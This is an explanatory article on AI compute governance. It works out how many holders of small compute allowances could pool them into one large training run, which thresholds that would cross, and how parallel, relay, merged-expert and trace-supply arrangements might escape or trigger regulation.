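# Pooling small compute allowances into one large AI training run

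## Compute allowances, thresholds and what pooling means

Compute pooling means combining AI computing power from several holders (firms, states or institutions), each with a separate permitted amount, to train one model. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and governments have begun to use this computing requirement to regulate AI. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the usual reasons. The amount of computation used to train a model roughly tracks both its capabilities and its cost. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. Some of the resulting rules and proposals set a limit for each holder, while others set one for each site or each model. A limit per holder leaves a gap when many holders, each within its limit, train a model together.

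This section uses the example of thirty unrelated holders, each with computing power equal to 1,700 NVIDIA H100 chips. The 1,700 figure comes from an exemption in an export rule that the US government has since withdrawn. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the exemption as 1,700 H100s without a licence, and a government notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, gives it as 26.9 million units of "Total Processing Performance" per end user per calendar year.

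An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The specification page Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* lists double that, but the higher figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros. Real training runs reach only part of a chip's top speed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the typical share at 20 to 60% and the typical length of a leading run at two to four months. So 40% for 100 days is a middling case, and for one holder it gives:

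1,700 chips × 9.89×10^14 operations per second × 0.40 × 8.64×10^6 seconds ≈ 5.8×10^24 operations

For all thirty:

30 × 5.8×10^24 ≈ 1.7×10^26 operations

Each holder alone stays below 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Together they pass 10^26, where California's law on frontier models begins to apply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. It takes two holders to cross the EU threshold and eighteen to cross California's. One holder alone would need about 3,000 days, more than eight years, to do what the pool does in 100 days.

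These results depend somewhat on the assumed utilisation and duration. At 60% utilisation for 120 days, a single holder reaches about 1.05×10^25 and crosses the EU threshold alone. At 20% for 60 days, all thirty holders together reach only 5.2×10^25, which is below California's threshold.

### Measuring a training run

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one calculation, typically a multiplication or addition of two numbers. Total FLOP, or "training compute", measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler calculate that an NVIDIA A100, an older chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week.

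Limits on total computation and limits on computing speed catch different people. Someone with few chips and no deadline can eventually exceed a limit on the total, while someone with an enormous cluster exceeds a limit on speed before training anything. Keep the Future Human proposes both a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network and a separate limit on speed.

The calculation for the thirty holders started from the hardware. A developer can also start from the model, and Erben and colleagues set out the standard approximation:

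C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments, for a language model) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. In a model that switches on only some of its parameters for any given token, N counts only the active ones. The formula leaves out work that grows with the length of the training texts, but this is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed count.

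At the speeds assumed above, one of the thirty holders would need about 650 days to train a model of Llama's size, and the pool would need about 22. A single allowance is still substantial. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100, and that is only a fifth more chips than one holder has.

The formula doesn't depend on who owns the chips or where they are, so a model with a given N and D takes about the same number of operations whether one firm performs them or thirty do. But the model may learn less from those operations if copies of it train far apart and exchange updates only occasionally. The pool's *effective compute*, meaning the compute a single-site run would need to produce an equally good model, may therefore fall short of 1.7×10^26.

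A compute allowance can be a quantity of chips or of use. An allowance of chips limits how many chips a holder has but not how long they run. In a full year at 40% utilisation, 1,700 H100s perform about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, twice the EU figure. An allowance of use limits the operations a holder may perform in a period, say 5.8×10^24 FLOP every 100 days, on any number of chips. A regulator has to know where the chips are to enforce the first kind and has to meter operations to enforce the second. Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judge that cloud companies can already estimate how many operations a large training workload uses, so metering looks practicable at least for rented chips.

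### Which limits pooling leaves untouched

Laws and proposals contain four kinds of limit, which are easy to confuse because they all tend to be called "compute caps" or "compute thresholds".

| Limit | What it restricts | Thirty holders working apart | Thirty holders pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate cap | The compute of all holders added together | 51,000 chips | 51,000 chips |
| Holder's allowance | The chips or operations of one holder | 1,700 chips each | 1,700 chips each |
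| Run threshold | The total FLOP used to train one model | 5.8×10^24 for each of thirty models | 1.7×10^26 for one model |
| Cluster threshold | The speed or memory of chips that are connected or placed together | 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s at each site | The same at each site, or 5.0×10^19 FLOP/s if the sites count as one cluster |

Pooling does not change the figures for the aggregate cap or the holder's allowance. This is harmless for the aggregate cap, which is meant to limit the total number of chips, because pooling adds no chips.

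Pooling is a problem for compute allowances because it leaves each holder's figure unchanged. The US notice described the exempt quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models", which is a sensible reason for an exemption if each buyer trains alone. If buyers can train together, their combined compute may no longer be well below that amount, even though each buyer still complies with the rule.

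Aggregate caps also have a weakness, because some chips may not count towards them. According to Tom's Hardware, chips under the US exemption did not count towards national limits. All thirty holders, with 51,000 chips between them, could have been in one country with a limit of 50,000 without using any of that limit.

The run threshold is the only limit for which pooling must raise the measured compute. If the thirty holders train a single model, its training compute is 1.7×10^26 FLOP, regardless of who owned the hardware. A run threshold therefore still works in principle when holders pool. In practice, someone has to add up the thirty contributions and someone has to bear the resulting duty, and a badly drafted rule may identify neither. The EU and California thresholds trigger duties but don't forbid the run, so an open pool above them can be lawful. Some proposals are stricter. *An international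 treaty to implement a global compute cap* introduces a draft, co-written by Andrea Miotti, that would ban the development of AI systems above a set level of compute. Despite the title, the draft sets a run threshold with a prohibition attached, because it restricts each system rather than the world's total.

Whether a cluster threshold covers pooled compute depends on how it defines "cluster". Heim and Koessler point out that the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had a cluster threshold for reporting alongside its run threshold. It applied to anyone who possessed computing infrastructure above a certain speed, whether or not anyone trained a model on it. *Governing Through the Cloud* defines a cluster as a group of linked computers that can work together on a task. Thirty sites that exchange model updates over the internet arguably meet that definition, but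 they would not meet one that required a single building or a very fast connection.

### Pooling compared with buying allowances

Buying allowances can also lead to one very large training run, but it leaves different evidence. Suppose a public register records how many chips each holder may have. If one of the thirty holders buys out the other twenty-nine, its balance rises from 1,700 chips to 51,000 and theirs fall to zero. The register would show this concentration, and a ceiling on individual balances would prevent it.

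In a pool, the thirty holders keep their chips and each runs a share of the training, so every balance is still 1,700 when the model is finished. If the allowances are for use, each account falls by 5.8×10^24 FLOP, just as it would have if the thirty had trained unrelated small models. The holders pool their compute by agreeing on which program to run and who gets the result, and a register of balances does not record that agreement. A ceiling on balances may still be worth having against hoarding, but it does not limit pooling.

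The same ambiguity already exists within a single customer's account. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes a hypothetical developer whose total compute use is large enough to raise the question of whether it trained one large model or several smaller ones. The developer then has to show its cloud provider that it trained several, because the total alone doesn't reveal this. With thirty holders the problem is worse, because no single holder's total is large enough to raise the question.

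### Proposals for tradable compute permits

No tradable compute quota is in force anywhere. *LLM Harms* (2025) lists cap-and-trade for FLOP among ideas that have circulated in policy discussions and still need pilots. Two more detailed proposals from early 2026 differ on whether training needs a permit, which is the point that matters most for pooling.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Joel Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) outlines a scheme modelled on the EU's carbon market. A regulator would use compute thresholds and related signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute for such runs in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits denominated in units of compute. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier, so that a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits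 for the same run. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the scheme.

Christoph argues for regulating compute because it is a physical quantity that cloud companies already meter and bill by the hour. He lists "preventing developers from fragmenting workloads to stay below thresholds" among the serious design problems that remain unsolved.

Permits under this scheme apply only to high-stakes runs, so what the thirty holders need depends on whether the regulator counts their pool as one run or thirty. If it counts as one run, the pool needs permits for 1.7×10^26 FLOP, adjusted for risk. If it counts as thirty runs of 5.8×10^24 FLOP and the high-stakes threshold is 10^25, the pool needs no permits and uses up none of the cap. An aggregate cap still limits pooled training only if small runs count towards it or someone recognises them as parts of a large one. Accurate metering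 doesn't help much here, since it would only produce thirty small readings.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to make AI more efficient and to help smaller companies, and they would leave training alone. A blanket cap on compute for development, they fear, would be unrealistic and would damage research. Their annual cap covers only inference, the running of finished models for users. Each company above a certain size would receive free allowances:

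A = O × B × C

O is the company's output in FLOP, B is a benchmark for the power an efficient company needs per FLOP, and C is an adjustment that a regulator can set for each company. A company that needs less power than the benchmark has spare allowances, which it may sell or bank for later years.

To show that this reduces computation, Bornstein and Bedi model a company that weighs the benefit of better performance against cost. Write *x* for the FLOP it uses, *a* for the cost of each FLOP, *b* for the market price of permission to use one, and *k* for how quickly extra compute improves results. Without the scheme, the company's best choice is

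x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With the scheme it becomes

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

which is smaller whenever *b* is above zero. The reason is simple enough: every FLOP the company uses is now one it cannot sell, or one it must buy. The size of the allowance drops out of the answer. In this model the price does all the work, and Bornstein and Bedi take the price as given instead of deriving it from the cap, so the result cannot tell a regulator how tight a cap would have to be.

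If allowances don't cover training, the thirty holders could use 1.7×10^26 FLOP to train a joint model without drawing on their allowances. They would need allowances only once they started serving the model to the public.

### Compute structuring, distributed training and decentralised training

The fragmentation that worries Christoph is known as compute structuring, which Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, define as splitting or modifying compute workloads to avoid regulation. The term comes from banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by breaking large sums into smaller ones. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, warned early that AI developers might similarly break a big project into sub-projects that each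 fall below a reporting threshold for compute. Congress made structuring bank transactions a crime in 1986, according to *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), though Egan and Heim credit the PATRIOT Act of 2001.

Structuring and pooling can look identical from inside a data centre, since both can appear as a moderate workload, below every threshold, that regularly exchanges data with others like it. In structuring, one developer splits up a large run, whereas in pooling, many holders of small allowances combine them. Thirty universities that publish their agreement and report the joint model are only pooling, but they would also be structuring if they split the work so that no one had to report it.

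Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies verify who their customers are, including who ultimately owns them, to catch a single entity posing as several. That should work against a developer with thirty shell companies, but thirty unrelated holders pooling their allowances would pass the check because they really are different customers.

Writers often use *distributed training* and *decentralised training* interchangeably, but Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose to distinguish them in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In distributed training, a central entity coordinates one training run across several physically distant sites. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the compute and no central entity coordinates the run. Their example is INTELLECT-1, which many contributors trained together over the internet, although they add that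 no project had yet become fully decentralised.

The thirty holders don't fit either definition neatly. They have many owners, as INTELLECT-1 did, but if they sign a contract and appoint an operator, they also have a central coordinator, as OpenAI's run did. The operator probably matters more to someone drafting a rule, because a law can require it to add up the thirty contributions and report the total, however many owners there are. Kryś and colleagues describe the hard case as a peer-to-peer network, in which machines coordinate directly with one another and new ones join without anybody's approval. Such a network could use the same 1.7×10^26 FLOP without anyone being responsible for counting it.

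Kryś and colleagues also sort training runs by the number of parties and the number of locations, and there is no example of many parties with all their compute in one place. The thirty holders could create one by shipping their chips to a shared hall. They would avoid the losses from slow connections, but any cluster threshold would then apply to all 51,000 chips together.

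## Four ways to combine separately held compute

The thirty holders could combine their compute in four main ways. They could train copies of one model at the same time and regularly merge what the copies have learned. They could take turns, each continuing the training where the previous holder stopped. They could train separate parts of a model and join them at the end. Or most of them could produce training material for a single holder to train on. These arrangements need very different amounts of communication and time, and the figures each holder has to report depend on the arrangement, so a rule written for one arrangement may not cover the others.

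### A joint run in parallel

In a parallel run, each holder has a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. At agreed intervals, the holders exchange the changes training has made to their copies, average those changes, and continue from the same averaged model. Inside a data centre, chips do this after every batch of data. Holders connected by the internet would do it far less often, using methods such as DiLoCo that let each copy train alone for many steps.

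Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that INTELLECT-1's contributors trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising. At that ratio, 100 days of computing would take the thirty holders about 118 days. But INTELLECT-1 had only 10 billion parameters, and its contributors sent one byte for each. At one byte per parameter, holders training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would each have to send 405 gigabytes per exchange, which takes about five and a half minutes on a line of 10 gigabits per second.

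The contract has to fix the starting model, the code, the division of the data and the timetable of exchanges, and say what happens when a holder falls behind or leaves. Every holder ends up with a complete copy of the trained model, so the contract also has to settle who may use or publish it. Pluralis Research, a company working on decentralised training, instead splits the model across contributors, so that each holds only some of the layers. A contract for that kind of run would have to say who may assemble the full model.

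A holder that counted only its own chips would report 5.8×10^24 FLOP. Adding up the thirty figures is easy in an open pool because all the holders run the same program over the same dates, and the operator needs a list of holders anyway to schedule the exchanges.

Apart from bandwidth, the main limit is the loss of effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, and the loss grows with the number of copies.

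### A relay

In a relay, the first holder uses up its allowance training a model, then passes the partly trained model to the second holder, and so on. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward way to split up a run because it changes little besides the logistics. The model also learns as much from each computing operation as it would under a single owner.

Each holder passes the next one the model's parameters and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter, so that training can continue smoothly. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, this is about 5 terabytes if each parameter needs three 32-bit numbers. That is a lot of data, but thirty holders would send it only twenty-nine times.

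The drawback is that thirty stints of 100 days take 3,000 days, a little over eight years. The total passes 10^25 FLOP during the second stint but doesn't pass 10^26 until the eighteenth, nearly five years in. Seferis and Fist assume that no developer would want to spend more than about 18 months on a run. Five holders could complete their stints in that time, reaching about 2.9×10^25 FLOP together. On that assumption, a relay is a practical way to exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

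All this assumes that the allowance limits how many chips each holder has. In that case a relay saves no time, because one holder working alone would finish just as soon. A relay matters much more if the allowance limits how many operations each holder runs. A cloud company could then rent the same 51,000 chips to each holder in turn. Each holder would use up its 5.8×10^24 operations in about three days and eight hours, and the thirtieth would finish on day 100. This relay would be as fast as the parallel run and would avoid the parallel run's losses, since all the chips are in one place. A cluster threshold could still apply to the site, but every holder would have stayed within its allowance.

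The contract has to settle the order of the holders, the data each one uses, and a common plan for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower the learning rate during a run, so the first holder has to know how many others will follow. The early holders also take a risk they wouldn't take in a parallel run. The first holder has only an early version of the model and depends on a promise that the last holder will send back the finished one.

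How the law treats further training of an existing model determines what each holder reports. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a developer that has a model trained with just under the threshold amount of compute and trains it further, again using less than the threshold. The total may be well above the threshold. They found that the Biden administration's executive order left it unclear whether the later training counted, whereas the EU's threshold refers to cumulative compute.

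Their remedy is to count further training once it exceeds 15% of the compute that went into the original model. The figure comes from a scaling law, an observed relationship between compute and a model's error. They take a 2% reduction in error as the smallest improvement that is statistically detectable, and calculate how much more compute it requires:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. In a relay, the second holder doubles the compute spent on the model and is clearly covered. But the eighth holder adds only a seventh of what the first seven have spent, or 14.3%, and every later holder adds less. If each holder could compare its own compute with the total already spent on the model it received, twenty-three of the thirty would be exempt. Pistillo and Villalobos intend regulators to add up successive rounds of training, which would deal with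 this.

### Separately trained parts joined later

Holders can each train a specialised version of the same model, and someone can join the versions afterwards. This avoids both the constant exchanges of a parallel run and the waiting of a relay. The joining usually relies on a design called a mixture of experts. Each layer of an ordinary language model has an attention part, which relates the tokens of a text to one another, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts has several feedforward parts side by side, the "experts", and a small router that chooses which of them process each token.

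Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, set out the method in three steps:

1. **Branch.** They made three copies of Llama 2 7B, a model that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens.
2. **Train.** They trained one copy on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion tokens of code and one on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The copies exchanged nothing.
3. **Mix.** They put the feedforward parts of the three copies and of the original model side by side as four experts, averaged all the other parameters, and added a router that picks two experts for each token. They then trained the combined model on another 80 billion tokens from all the sources.

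The copies had become better at their own subjects and worse at others. The code specialist's score on a trivia test fell from 58.5 to 29.9. The combined model avoided most of this loss and averaged 47.9 across all the tests, against 40.7 for the original Llama and 44.5 for a single ordinary model trained further on the same data. The comparison with the ordinary model somewhat favors the combined model, which uses more parameters per token. A fairer comparison is with a mixture of experts that Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained jointly throughout, using slightly more computing time. It averaged 47.3, so training the copies separately doesn't seem to have lowered the combined model's score.

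But the last step is a joint run, which took 23% of the compute. If the thirty holders divided their 1.7×10^26 FLOP the same way, the joint run would need about 4×10^25 FLOP, or nearly seven allowances, so they would have to pool compute for it in some other way.

Later work has largely removed this stage. In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), each participant starts from the same public model and adds one new expert beside the original. The participant trains the new expert and its entry in the router, while the public model's parameters stay frozen. Because all the new experts learn to work alongside the same frozen model, they also work reasonably well together when combined.

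With four experts, the merged model scored 46.7 without joint training and 47.8 after a brief tuning of the router on public data. A jointly trained mixture of experts scored 46.3 with the same number of FLOP and 51.5 with twice as many. When the participants trained their experts without the frozen model beside them, the merged model scored only 38.8. Equal FLOP is the relevant comparison for holders with fixed allowances, and merging does well in it. However, most of the training came before the split. The public model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, and each expert on only 50 billion.

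Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. They added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter model, which raised its average score from 31.3 to 49.1. Retraining the model on everything gave 50.5. The gap was larger in code, where the merged model scored 49.9 and the retrained one 59.6. They also tried a cruder form of merging, averaging the parameters of specialised models. When the specialists had trained extensively on their subjects, the result scored only 6.5, far below the model they started from.

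The largest number of contributors in this line of work is twenty, in a small-scale study by Kumaresan (2026), in *KALAVAI*. Each contributor trains an identical copy of an open model without communicating, and a trained router then weighs the outputs of all the copies. With three specialists of 410 million parameters each, the merged model's error was 7.7% lower than the best specialist's and about equal to that of one model trained on all the data. Kumaresan also found that merging helps more when the specialists have moved further from their starting point:

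gain ≈ 0.82 × divergence − 2.72

Both quantities are percentages, and divergence is how much the specialists improve on the starting model in their own subjects. Merging gains nothing when divergence is below about 3.3%. The line is based on six data points, so it is a rough guide at best.

Two other results from the study are discouraging for a large pool. Every specialist has to process every token, so a model merged from thirty specialists would take about thirty times as much compute to run as one specialist. A single 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained centrally, also beat the merged 410-million-parameter models, with an error 10.9% below the best specialist's.

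In a parallel run or a relay, the thirty holders can put all their compute into one large model. If they merge parts, they get thirty additions to a starting model, whose quality probably matters more than anything they add. One holder could train the starting model within a single allowance, which would limit it to 5.8×10^24 FLOP. Or the holders could start from a public model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8×10^25 FLOP, none of it from their allowances. It is unknown whether merging works at that scale, because all four studies used starting models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

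The contract has to name the exact starting model, since merging fails or works less well when the copies begin from different versions. It also has to assign each holder a subject, specify which parameters must stay frozen, and appoint someone to train the router. It can also let a holder withdraw their part of the model with unusually little disruption. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from their finished model, performance fell on news writing but hardly at all on unrelated tasks.

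Each holder would report 5.8×10^24 FLOP of further training on an existing model, and whoever merged the parts might report almost nothing. To reach the total, a rule would have to count the parts' compute toward the merged model. This is the only arrangement that Seferis and Fist concede could defeat their proposed detection method, because the holders exchange hardly any data while they train.

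### Supplying material to one trainer

In the last arrangement, only one holder updates the model's parameters, and the others use their compute to produce text for the model to learn from. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program grades the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. An attempt in which the model writes out its working is called a reasoning trace. Producing traces takes a lot of computation, and contributors can do it independently of one another.

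*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of this kind by the company Prime Intellect. The company started from QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that was already good at reasoning. In each round, the trainer sent contributors the current parameters (62 gigabytes), which took about 14 minutes. The contributors generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems in mathematics and coding. Trusted machines checked the work, and the trainer used the accepted answers to update the model eight times before sending out the next version. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines contributed.

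The training was asynchronous, so contributors didn't wait for the newest version of the model. They generated traces with parameters at least two rounds old while the trainer worked on earlier batches. Tests on a smaller model had shown that delays of up to four steps did no visible harm. Asynchronous training has a big advantage over a parallel run, where contributors with slow connections hold up everyone else.

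An open network also has to guard against cheating. Each contributor submitted a kind of fingerprint of the model's internal state that let checkers tell whether the contributor had run the right model. A fixed formula assigned the problems so nobody could pick easy ones. Contributors whose work failed the checks paid a penalty and had to leave. Thirty known institutions could probably use lighter checks, but their contract would still need to define acceptable work and specify who bears the cost of rejected traces.

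The resulting model scored only slightly higher than the one it started from on a 2024 mathematics competition (78.8 against 76.6) and a coding test (67.8 against 66.1), and it was slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already undergone. The run is good evidence that the arrangement works technically, but we can't infer much from it about how much capability the arrangement can add.

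Generation took about 4.5 times as much compute as training, which limits how many holders can take part. A trainer with 5.8×10^24 FLOP could use about 2.6×10^25 FLOP of generation, the combined allowances of four or five other holders, for a total of 3.2×10^25 FLOP. Using all twenty-nine would require 29 times as much generation as training. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the ratio to rise, because harder problems take a model more attempts per success. Generation also uses chips less efficiently than training, so somewhat more holders could contribute if the allowances limit chips.

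Prime Intellect's next model was larger and much stronger. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports a score of 90.8 on the same 2024 mathematics competition. But Epoch AI notes that the company trained this model centrally, so the result doesn't show that a bigger pool would work.

Research in 2026 has concentrated on reducing the data sent in these exchanges. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that each step of reinforcement learning changes the parameters so little that about 99% of them are unchanged after rounding to 16 bits. The trainer can therefore send only the parameters that changed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cuts each transmission from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes, and the contributors can still reconstruct the model exactly. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) tests a similar approach between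 separate clusters on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. *AuroraRL* (2026) presents a system with one central trainer and generators running on different types of chips across several clouds and regions.

Miahi and Belilovsky also adapted their method so that several trainers can share the updating. In their largest test, this version used less than a seventeenth of DiLoCo's traffic. If it works at scale, the trainer's allowance would no longer be the bottleneck, because five or six holders could train in parallel while the other twenty-four or so generated traces.

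Contributors can also use their compute to generate ordinary training text, known as synthetic data. The trainer doesn't have to send anything back to them, and they can finish before training begins. Such text can be used for distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which distilled models needed 60% less compute to match models trained from scratch, and they recommend that regulators account for savings of up to about tenfold. By those figures, a trainer that spent 5.8×10^24 FLOP could match a model trained from scratch with between 1.5×10^25 and 5.8×10^25 FLOP. The upper figure is doubtful here because, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure such savings, and because a new model can't gain much from existing models that are no better than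 it could become without them.

The trainer would report its own 5.8×10^24 FLOP. The suppliers might report no training, because generating text is inference. Under a cap like Bornstein and Bedi's, which covers only inference, the suppliers could instead use up their allowances while the trainer used none. The EU's AI Act avoids part of the problem by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data towards a model's training compute.

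The table compares the arrangements under a rule that combines different holders' compute only while they are training at the same time.

| Arrangement | Data exchanged | Calendar time | Would the rule capture the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | Updates about as large as the model, many times | About 100 days, plus time for exchanges | Yes |
| Relay | The partly trained model, 29 times | 3,000 days on 1,700 chips each; 100 days if all rent the same 51,000 chips in turn | No, only 5.8×10^24 FLOP at a time |
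| Parts joined later | The starting model once, then the finished parts | About 100 days if all train at once, plus the joining | Only if all train at once and the rule treats the parts as one model; it would omit the starting model's compute |
| Material for one trainer | Parameters out and traces back each round, or only text for synthetic data | As long as the trainer's run, plus any generation done beforehand | No, only the trainer's share, about 18% at INTELLECT-2's ratio |

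## Training one model across several large data centres

Large AI companies already train single models across several of their own data centres. The copies of the model combine their updates after every batch of data, as they would in one building, which avoids the losses from exchanging updates only occasionally. This requires extremely fast connections between the sites. A few large holders of compute with such connections could pool it in the same way.

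### Why training normally takes place in one building

Every chip in a training run does a share of the calculation, passes on its results, and waits for the others before starting the next step. One slow part therefore leaves all the other chips idle, as Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Developers shorten the wait by packing chips closely together. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a new site near Atlanta where up to 72 chips share a rack and exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second. A chip's connection to other racks carries 0.1 terabytes (800 gigabits) per second. Microsoft gave the building two storeys to shorten the cables. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, even tens of metres of extra fibre cause measurable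 delays, because chips combine results millions of times per training step.

Distance matters more for some ways of dividing the work than for others. In *tensor parallelism*, several chips split each large matrix multiplication and must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. If a model has 100 layers and the chips combine results four times per layer, twice while making a prediction and twice while working backwards from the error, they make 400 exchanges for every small group of texts. Light takes about 0.4 milliseconds to travel 83 km through fibre, so chips that far apart would spend a sixth of a second per group waiting for signals, and a training step contains many groups. Developers therefore normally keep tensor parallelism inside a rack or a building.

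In *pipeline parallelism*, each site holds different layers of the model. The first site passes its intermediate results for each token to the second, which later sends back the corresponding corrections. The traffic between two sites is

bits exchanged per step ≈ 2 × tokens per batch × values per token × bits per value

In data parallelism, as in the thirty holders' parallel run, each site has a complete copy of the model. The sites exchange *gradients*, which consist of one number per parameter and show how to change it. The traffic for each site is

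bits exchanged per step ≈ 2 × parameters × bits per value

The 2 is there because each site sends its own gradients and receives the combined ones.

*Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) favours pipeline parallelism between regions because the intermediate results are usually much smaller than the gradients, and cites a comparison in which pipeline parallelism trained models faster. But the two formulas show that the bandwidth saving depends on the batch size. For a model with a trillion parameters that passes on 20,000 values per token, the traffic is equal at a batch of 50 million tokens. DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens for its V3 model, so at that scale pipeline parallelism would save no bandwidth. Pipeline parallelism also leaves sites idle while they wait for one another's results, and slow links lengthen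 these idle periods, known as bubbles. *GeoPipe* (2025) presents a system that hides some of the delay by computing and communicating at the same time.

Data parallelism is simpler to run over long distances because the sites have to synchronise only once per step. Developers can still use the other two methods within each site.

### How much bandwidth data parallelism needs

With a trillion parameters and 16 bits per value, each site exchanges 32 terabits per step. A step might take 20 seconds, which is about what 51,000 H100s would need at 40% utilisation for one of DeepSeek's largest batches:

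2 × 10^12 × 16 bits ÷ 20 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second

At this speed, the exchange takes as long as the computation, so the sites must do both at once to avoid waiting. They would need a bandwidth of 32 terabits per second to finish the exchange in one second.

An ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 3,200 seconds, nearly an hour, to exchange the results of 20 seconds of computing. At that rate, a run that needs 100 days of computing would take about 44 years. Home connections are far slower. Epoch AI calculates that at 60 megabits per second, each update of DeepSeek V3 would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

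A pair of optical fibres can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, or 51.2 terabits per second in total, so 1.6 terabits per second would take up two channels. Big cloud companies have far more capacity; Microsoft puts the total for Azure's network at 18 petabits (18,000 terabits) per second. A company that doesn't want to lay its own cable can lease "dark fibre", which is unused fibre already in the ground, and attach its own equipment to each end.

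Holders without dedicated fibre would need training methods, such as DiLoCo, that cut communication but can make training less efficient. Using much bigger batches to exchange gradients less often isn't enough, because above a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra data hardly improves each update.

Latency, the time a signal takes to arrive, is a smaller problem for data parallelism. Fibre adds about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a signal crosses 1,000 km in 5 milliseconds, which is negligible in a 20-second step.

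Equipment failures can waste much of a large training run. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes hardware failures that interrupted training several times an hour. Training used to stop for ten minutes or more while Google's software waited for replacement machines. With the new version, it stops for tens of seconds, then continues on the remaining chips at about 97% of normal speed. At three failures an hour, ten-minute stops would waste half the run, and thirty-second stops would waste 2.5%. Linking sites adds another risk because a broken cable can cut off thousands of working chips at once.

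Chips also sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error. In its earlier report, *Gemini* (2023), Google expected this to affect training every week or two. Each holder in a pool would depend on the other holders' hardware, because data parallelism averages one site's bad gradients into every copy of the model.

### A design for 23 sites

In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Sevilla and Troynikov (2025) work out what a far larger run across many sites would require. Despite the title, their example is distributed training in the sense Kryś and colleagues propose, because one developer coordinates the run.

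Sevilla and Troynikov start from the difficulty of finding 10 gigawatts of electricity in one place, which is more than the largest US power plant can produce. Requests to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. They therefore look for gas plants in the eastern US that stand idle much of the time, and imagine a data centre beside each one.

| Assumption | Value |
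|---|---|
| Sites | 23, each near a plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare |
| Network | A 4,800 km ring of fibre, with 6 petabits per second in each direction between neighbours |
| Hardware | About 3.7 million chips |
| Training | 100 days at 30% utilisation, or 5×10^28 FLOP |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active for each token |
| Data | 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion |

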